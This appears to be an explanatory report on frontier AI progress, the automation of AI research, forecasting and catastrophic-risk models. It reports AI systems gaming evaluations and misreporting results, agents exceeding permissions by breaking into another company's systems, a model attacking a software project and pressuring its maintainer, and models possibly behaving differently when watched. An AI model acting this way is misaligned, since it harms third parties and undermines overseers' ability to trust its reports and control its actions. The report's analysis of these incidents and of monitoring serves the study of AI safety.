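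This number measures task length by how long people take. It's often misread as how long a model can work alone, but models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A model's success can also vary a lot among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

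Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon on METR's original chart doubled every four months. At that rate it would grow eightfold in a year, taking a 16-hour horizon to 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. But METR's measurements stopped being reliable at 16 hours, and it added a warning about this in May 2026, when it published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

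METR released an update on 20 November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that progress is also becoming harder to measure. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

Outside analysts have checked how much the measurements depend on METR's methods. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model that improved a little in that range could therefore appear to have improved a lot. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but above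 half an hour, where the current models are, difficulty again rises consistently with task length.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 16 hours might really be 7 hours or 37. If horizons double every four months, this error shifts the date at which AI reaches a given level by about five months, which makes little difference to whether that date is closer to 2027 or 2070.

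Whether the tasks resemble real work matters much more. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and the people it times know no more about a task's background than a new employee would. METR found that models do substantially worse when someone judges the whole piece of work. The writer Ramez Naam thinks this makes the famous charts badly misleading. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on research tasks inside their own companies. It compares them with the horizons expected from the same models' scores on Epoch's index, this time requiring 80% success. The expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September, Naam calculated an expected horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about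 12 minutes.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If performance on real work also doubled every four months, it would be only 20 months behind performance on tests, and Naam's comparison would only postpone the forecasts. Naam argues that real-work performance grows far more slowly, citing OpenAI's internal horizon, which rose much less between June and October than the charts predict. Four months is a short time to establish a trend, and the comparison leaves out Anthropic, which has published less data and may be ahead. But the 12-minute figure is a good reason not to think of a current model as an employee who can be left alone for days.

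### Has AI begun to automate AI research?

An AI system that could do AI research might bring all the other abilities sooner, so companies and their critics watch this ability closely. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that the leading companies regularly publish figures on it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

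Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person only supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology report on the figures, adds that Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

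To reach these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI had done. An obvious weakness is that a Claude model may overstate AI's share of the work. If it did so consistently, 26% would be too high, but the rise since February would still be real if the same model rated both months. The figure also doesn't distinguish between routine and important work.

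METR made a more independent assessment. From August to October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data, saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Globaia's summary, METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up and ruled out faster growth in computing power as an explanation. Most of the gain came from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but the researchers described "signs of life".

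Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in its August risk report, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI was doubling the speed of its research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027* (2026) notes that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more about six weeks earlier. He adds that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, and that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, with Mythos.

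Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's judgement deserves weight because it saw the data and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But readers who accept the twofold figure are trusting METR's experts, who would not have been surprised by a speed-up of only 30%.

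AI does much worse when it has to do a whole research project alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch asked two models to invent a better way to train a language model. Human researchers had recently published such a method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, but neither model had seen it. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. A generous reading would give it 35%, but its method slowed training considerably. Epoch put Claude Fable 5 at 2%, and Owen and Bye write that its technique failed to improve performance.

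Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the good ones. If luck typically moves a score by one point, the best of 20 identical runs will on average be nearly two points above the typical run, even if the method is useless. The models' written reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

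Newer models that seemed able to recall the human method did better but still fell short of the original result, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 started to build it but stopped after several bad experiments.

Other tests had similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its staff, who considered none of the designs useful. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch's work, such as graphic design and planning research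 projects. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. That is far better than in an earlier attempt, when AI failed every task that one Epoch researcher tried to hand over, but a person would still have to finish the work.

All this is compatible with a twofold speed-up. Suppose half the time on a research project goes into programming and running experiments, and the other half into choosing questions and interpreting results. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the project takes 55% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even if the first half took no time at all, the project would only be twice as fast. A much larger speed-up would require AI to take over choosing questions and interpreting results, which it does badly in these tests.

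On this simple model, Anthropic's acceleration should soon level off unless AI's judgement improves. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) describes coding agents that speed up the company's research but still perform unevenly. AI's judgement may well improve quickly, as its coding did. But reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and nobody can check within an hour whether a new research direction was worth taking.

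### What did the incidents of July 2026 reveal?

Tests of ability don't show what a model will do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. Two incidents in July 2026 provide some of the best evidence on that question.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and entered another company's systems to cheat on an evaluation, causing little damage. METR has since published a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. OpenAI built a new test based on the incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards that surround the released product, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra never did so.

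OpenAI designed the test to tempt the model and left the safeguards off, so the 48% doesn't measure how often the model would fail in ordinary use. It does make the original incident hard to dismiss as a freak accident. The 0% is encouraging, but a model that passes 100 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, which would be a lot for agents that work around the clock. OpenAI also knew by then which failure to look for. Its result suggests that developers can correct a known fault, but it is less reassuring about faults they haven't seen.

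The other incident happened while the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, was testing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. It tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, the institute says that no harm resulted.

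One possible excuse is that the model took everything for a simulation. To test this, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. The model may not have believed that the target was real, so the replay doesn't completely rule out the excuse. But when researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that it would be harmful. This shows that a model can correctly identify an attack as harmful when asked and still carry one out during a task. Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

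Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. This makes the improvement hard to interpret, because training may have made them less willing to attack, or they may have become better at noticing when researchers are watching. When Carlsmith wrote in 2021, his worry about capable systems that behave well only under observation was mostly theoretical. The institute's result doesn't confirm it, but researchers now have to consider it when interpreting their own test results.

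Anthropic's monitoring figures give some idea of how often models misbehave in everyday work, which neither incident shows. In August its agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic system blocked more than 20,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. Many of these were probably careless mistakes. IT之家 reports that another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sends the 50 or so most urgent to people. So people read about one flagged transcript in 2,000, and Anthropic relies on software to sort out the rest.

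On 24 November the news site Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models are safe to release. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think they can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

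OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. It has a point about internal models, because the agents that reached Hugging Face came from a test, not a product on sale. The report is evidence of what staff believe, and "many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the workforce. But these people have used the models, and their companies lose money when a model stays unreleased, so their doubts are unlikely to be advertising.

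### When do forecasters expect AI to replace AI researchers?

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecast for the arrival of what it calls a Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines its arrival roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, gave a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. All of the forecasters now think it will likely happen in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

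Their method has changed. The original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) an "Automated Coder" would need. This is an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this approach has huge weaknesses. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

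By August they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. They take the part of the speed-up above 1 and estimate how quickly it doubles. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the extra part is 0.5. If that doubles every six months, engineers will work 2 times as fast after six months, 3 times after a year and 5 times after 18 months. They then project when the speed-up will reach the level expected of an Automated Coder.

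METR's report on Anthropic prompted the November revision. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the change, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

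The forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate for one company being right. METR puts the speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, so the gain over normal speed could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2. If that gain doubles every six months, it takes about 16 months to grow from 0.3 to 2, so METR's uncertainty alone could move a date in 2027 well into 2028. The forecast also assumes that nobody substantially slows development on purpose, and Anthropic has since delayed its next big training run, though only by weeks. Most importantly, it assumes that AI that helps with research will become able to do research itself, and Epoch's experiment gives reason to doubt that this will happen smoothly.

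Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in November in *'I was seriously wrong'*. Its forecasts generally rest more on members' judgement than on a formal model. The two revisions are not fully independent, because forecasters read the same reports. The three-year change also suggests that the earlier date was not very firm, and the new one may not be either.

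FutureSearch, a forecasting company, was more sceptical. It gave about a 30% chance that a developer would report crossing a threshold for automated AI research by late 2027. It considered the expected timelines for the major companies and Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, which says the model does not reach the company's thresholds for accelerating or automating machine-learning research. The forecast seems to date from October, before METR published its assessment.

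FutureSearch's 30% and the AI Futures Project's "likely" are estimates of different events. A company might cross its own threshold long before AI could replace the world's best researchers, which should make FutureSearch's event more probable. But that event also requires the company to admit crossing the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The gap between the forecasts may therefore reflect doubts about what companies will report as well as doubts about AI.

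### Where do "distant" and "hypothetical" still fit?

The ability to break into computer networks is partly here and partly still to come. AI has done most of the work in a state's espionage campaign, and AI agents have broken into a company without anyone asking them to. Amodei's swarm that takes over the internet is still hypothetical, but he expects it to be possible by September 2027 at the latest. The ability will also spread. The best models that anyone can download score about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Safeguards on a closed model may therefore give the rest of the world only about half a year to repair its software.

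AI already helps AI researchers, and that help probably explains most of a large speed-up at one leading company, but no AI has yet shown that it can replace good researchers. Even FutureSearch puts the chance of automated research by late 2027 at 30%, which is far too high for a government to plan as if it were decades away. A date in the 2030s is still quite possible if judgement turns out to be much harder to train than coding.

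Models already show a tendency to ignore limits, but so far they have done so for small ends, such as a better score. The most hypothetical danger is an AI system that takes power and keeps it while people try to stop it. Nobody has published evidence of a system that could do this. It would have to work reliably for months, and Naam's figures suggest that current models can't do so even for an afternoon. It would also have to overcome the institutional obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues describe. How soon such a system could exist depends mostly on whether AI learns to do research alone, and the first evidence of that would probably come from models that only their developers can use.

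## Can today's rivalry between states lead to the feared catastrophe?

The first people to see an AI do research on its own would be employees of competing companies, whose governments are also competing with one another. This rivalry could push a company to build a system it can't control, sooner and with fewer precautions than it otherwise would. It could also multiply smaller harms from AI not much better than today's until a society is too weak to recover from the next shock.

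### Why a race punishes caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the pressure to skip precautions. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

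A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. With an enmity of 0, it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The last variable, µ, is the highest possible capability, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. When µ is high, teams tend to be far apart in capability, so skipping precautions seldom changes who wins.

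Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and µ is 1.5. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.75. A team that cut its safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by about 0.67 percentage points. A win is worth 0.75 to it, so it would gain 0.005. But it already wins half the time, and those wins would be one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, so it would also lose 0.005. It therefore has no reason to change its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

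Now suppose both teams learn that their capabilities are 1.2 and 0.8. If the leader kept its safety at 0.75, its score would be 0.45, and the follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.35. The follower would do so because it prefers even a 35% chance of success to a rival's victory. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.4. The follower could then draw level only by giving up every precaution, which would guarantee a disaster, so it stops trying and the leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

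Other pairs of capabilities give other results. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these average chances of disaster when µ is 1.5:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

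As expected, hatred between teams and extra competitors make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues did not expect that information about the teams' capabilities would do so too. Teams have a reason to take risks when they know they are weak, and to take them before a rival does when they know that rival is close behind.

This complicates the case for more openness. The figures that Anthropic wants the leading companies to publish, for instance, would help each of them see who is ahead. But the teams in the model can't make agreements or inspect one another's precautions, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can hinder trust. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to hold back if they can hide their capabilities. Inspectors who confirm that a competitor is keeping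 its precautions are probably more useful than a public ranking of who is closest to the goal.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied a race between human players, who chose between safe and unsafe development in a game of at least five rounds. After the fifth, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The experiment tested whether players respond mainly to the size of the risk, their own taste for risk, or their position in the race, and found that falling behind drove the unsafe choices. This is modest support for the idea that a competitor who falls behind is dangerous, because the players risked nothing beyond losing a game.

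### A common rule and a voluntary accord

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model in which three laboratories decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They start with AI that automates coding and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three. When they race, they finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A rule that bound all three and maximized their joint profit would extend the time to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

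The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, so none of this is a forecast. The model is more useful for explaining why the laboratories go so fast. Each bears only a third of the danger that its speed adds, and each improves its chance at a commercial prize by arriving early. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the risk would fall to 12%. If the laboratories still competed for the prize but each had to take into account all the danger it added, the risk would be 33%. A laboratory that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

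Under Gan's common rule, the laboratories would spend 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, which is nearly a halt. An agreement that could delay the finish by at most a year would still leave a 47% risk. The benefit also depends on safety researchers learning something in the extra time. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only prolong the exposure, and in the model even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down.

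On 29 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects the companies to race as fast as before, since each still gains as much from hurrying. Even if every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racing risk in his model would fall only to about 54%, because greater safety would lead laboratories to race faster. But Gan assumes that safety effort changes only when somebody imposes it. If audits embarrass careless companies into doing better, the accord could help more than his headline result suggests.

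### "What about China?"

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. When Amodei called for a joint slowdown in September, critics replied that China would not wait. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) praised President Trump's instincts on the matter.

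Amodei shares much of this worry. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power. In his essay proposing the slowdown, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script, Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Its suspicion is understandable, since a slowdown in which one side keeps most of the chips also preserves that side's lead.

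Americans who worry about the race often claim a lead of about six months over China. Mantell and Stewart found that downloadable models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by a roughly similar margin, and the best downloadable models are Chinese. But that comparison covers only released models, and neither government can be sure what unreleased models the other country's laboratories have.

A slowdown may use up less of the six-month lead than its length suggests. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. If every week of delay cost a week of progress, this would use almost a quarter of the lead. But the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay in dangerous capabilities of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low.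 Anthropic has not stopped its research, so its staff and their AI agents can keep looking for better methods before the big training run starts.

Investors didn't seem to regard the delay as a surrender. *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. This is some evidence that restraint isn't always commercially ruinous, though a delay of two or three days is a weak test.

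Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, as an experiment, and he wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects the longer wait to delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model, so their result is not independent. They found a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait would use up about two thirds of a six-month lead over China if China did not slow down.

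So the United States could probably observe the waiting period on its own without falling behind China. It could not do the same for the "extra year or two" that Amodei says would greatly reduce the danger, unless Chinese laboratories depend so heavily on American discoveries that they would slow down too. Lifland thinks even two years is too little. He wants many years of slowdown, which he thinks would probably require an agreement with China, and he would pause research immediately to show Beijing that the offer is serious. If talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project had proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040.

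The objection about China is much weaker against ordinary precautions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the rules safety campaigners actually ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%. The exact figure is a guess, but tests and incident reports would clearly slow America down far less than a two-year pause, so a politician who uses the same objection against both is overstating it.

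### What would the winner win?

The urgency of the AI race depends on what the winner would gain. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in the best model would become military domination, since factories, energy, minerals, engineers and allies matter too. He also asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of these irrelevant.

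The fear that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would dominate irreversibly has already shaped policy. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, it was part of the reason the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this fear corresponds to a high value of *e*, which measures how bad a team thinks a rival's victory would be relative to a disaster. A team that can either build its own AI or let a rival build one that is certain to be safe will accept any risk of disaster up to *e*. Officials who think a rival's victory would be a fifth as bad as a disaster should therefore tolerate a 20% risk of disaster to prevent it, and those who think it would be just as bad should tolerate almost any risk.

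This makes a prediction in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) sound less extreme. The paper predicts that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they could not bear to fall behind. They could do this without being reckless if they were afraid enough of the other side. Anything that makes a rival's victory less frightening, such as a credible promise to share the benefits of AI or not to use it to overthrow other governments, would therefore reduce the danger.

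The Chinese Communist Party also seems to see a danger that winning the race would not remove. In November 2026, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay contradicts the assumption that only Americans take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies will slow down. American laboratories have warned of the same danger for years while building increasingly powerful models. Two governments that fear a disaster can still race, as the teams in the model do, if neither trusts the other to stop.

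### A catastrophe made of smaller harms

Rivalry might do permanent damage even if no AI ever escapes control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, caused by one abrupt event, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Most writers on existential risk have the decisive kind in mind. The philosopher Toby Ord made decisiveness part of the concept when he wrote that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

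Kasirzadeh's example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have nearly destroyed public debate, governments of every kind watch their citizens, and insecure household devices give criminals a way into networks. None of these problems would end civilization on its own.

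In Kasirzadeh's scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people riot. Because nobody knows which announcements are real, governments struggle to restore order. They are also too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh suggests that in a healthier world, the same attack would do severe but temporary damage instead of ending civilization.

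Weakening a society can make collapse much more likely even if shocks become no more common. Suppose a severe shock has a 2% chance of happening in any year, and a healthy society has a 1% chance of collapsing when it does. The chance of a collapse within 50 years is then about 1%. If accumulated harms raise the chance that a shock causes a collapse to 10%, the 50-year figure rises to about 9.5%. If a cyberattack then triggered a collapse, an investigator who looked only at the attack would miss most of the cause.

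Kasirzadeh's story is grim in a familiar way, which makes it easy to miss how much AI progress it depends on. In it, AI systems maintain and improve themselves by 2040, and some can black out three continents. She is right that this is well short of superintelligence, but it is also well beyond what anyone has shown AI can do today.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) looks for ways that AI that already exists, or that companies have a clear path to building, could act as a risk factor. A risk factor, a term the paper takes from Ord, raises the probability of a catastrophe without being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity directly but could lead the combatants to use nuclear weapons or develop new biological ones.

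They trace several such paths. Recommendation software spreads false claims about vaccines, so fewer people cooperate in the next pandemic. It also deepens political divisions, which makes it harder to pass laws against long-term dangers. An AI arms race takes money and attention away from other threats. Quoting Ord, they note that the UN's Biological Weapons Convention had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. An arms race can also tempt developers to cut corners, which raises the risk from a misaligned system. This is the disaster that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, so the same rivalry adds to both kinds of risk.

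Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that they leave out AI's benefits and don't estimate its net effect. This omission matters because AI that spreads a rumour about a vaccine might also help to design the vaccine, and almost any important technology is a risk factor for something. The paths they describe are plausible, but that isn't enough to show that AI has raised the total risk, still less by how much.

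Companies' safety tests do little to fill this gap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six dangers. Frontier laboratories typically test their models for abilities related to three of them: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and a sudden loss of control. The other three are a gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. A company can test whether one model helps to make a pathogen, but the slower dangers come from thousands of users and institutions, so testing a single model would not reveal them.

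### Losing control without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a decline without a collapse. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People who are needed can strike, refuse an order or take their money elsewhere. If AI does the work, institutions can ignore people's wishes with fewer and fewer consequences.

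People might lose all influence over their future without any AI rebelling, through steps that could each look sensible. A company replaces its staff because AI is cheaper. A ministry lets AI draft its regulations because it is faster, and soon nobody there understands them well enough to object. Wealthy firms with few human employees then lobby for rules that suit them. An institution that keeps people in charge on principle may lose to competitors that don't, so it faces pressure to give way, similar to the pressure to skip precautions in a race.

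The danger Kulveit and colleagues describe depends on AI that can do most human work, which no company has yet built, so today's systems alone don't pose it. But it doesn't require a sudden leap in capability or a system that plots against its makers. Carlsmith's estimate doesn't fully cover this danger, since his premises concern misaligned systems that seek power.

Of these outcomes, a collapse seems the easiest to recover from. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and the population recovered within a few centuries. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past collapses were not final by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. That disruption shows how quickly harm can spread, but not that it lasts. The same connections allowed researchers to share the virus's genome within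 weeks and companies to supply vaccines within a year. A collapse would probably become existential only if it led to something worse, such as a nuclear war, in which case the war would be the catastrophe and the accumulated harms would be a risk factor for it.

A dictatorship with perfect surveillance would be harder to undo. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen count a stable, worldwide one as itself an existential catastrophe. Dictatorships have usually ended through a coup, a revolt, a lost war or a fight over the succession. AI could help a ruler prevent the first two, but as long as other powerful states exist, the regime can still lose a war or fall behind them. Rivalry between states is therefore a partial safeguard against permanent tyranny, even though it makes other catastrophes more likely.

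The case for irreversibility is strongest for gradual disempowerment, because people would lose the means of reversing it. For example, a general strike would achieve nothing if nobody needed the strikers' work. There is some reason for hope in Norway, whose government earns a great deal from oil and gas but still answers to its voters, because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. However, Norwegians still run the country's ministries, courts and army. No democracy has yet had machines as its soldiers and judges, so it is plausible but unproven that disempowerment would be permanent.

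### Whose security?

If rivalry makes all these outcomes more likely, it matters a great deal whether governments see AI as a threat to their own country or to everyone. The political scientist Nathan Sears applied the idea of survival interdependence to threats that no state can escape alone. A country normally protects itself by becoming stronger than its enemies, but that does not work against a danger that would kill everyone, whoever caused it. Each country's survival therefore depends on the restraint of the others.

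A misaligned superintelligence would threaten every state, including the one that built it, whereas a rival government whose superintelligence obeyed it would survive and perhaps prosper. Officials who mainly fear losing control of AI therefore have reason to cooperate, while those who mainly fear a Chinese or an American victory have reason to hurry. Much of the dispute over AI as a national security matter is about which outcome is more likely.

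Even governments that accept their interdependence may fail to act on it. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, but wanted inspections in place before it gave up its own. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first, and the arms race began even though both countries understood what the weapons could do.

After that failure, deterrence kept the peace instead, and some people want to copy it. But Gunitsky doubts that it would restrain an AI system that has no cities to lose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, avoids this problem because it proposes deterring the states that build such systems. Under its plan, called "mutual assured AI malfunction", if one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would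 sabotage the project. They might begin with cyberattacks on its training runs and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Knowing this, no government would make the bid.

The proposal's one real advantage is that it doesn't depend on trust. But while nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an obvious attack, this kind requires a government to act before the danger arrives, based on its own judgement of how close a rival has come. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate the company's speed-up. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know less, so its government might strike too early or too late. A cyberattack on a laboratory could also set off the kind of escalation that already worries people who study nuclear command systems.

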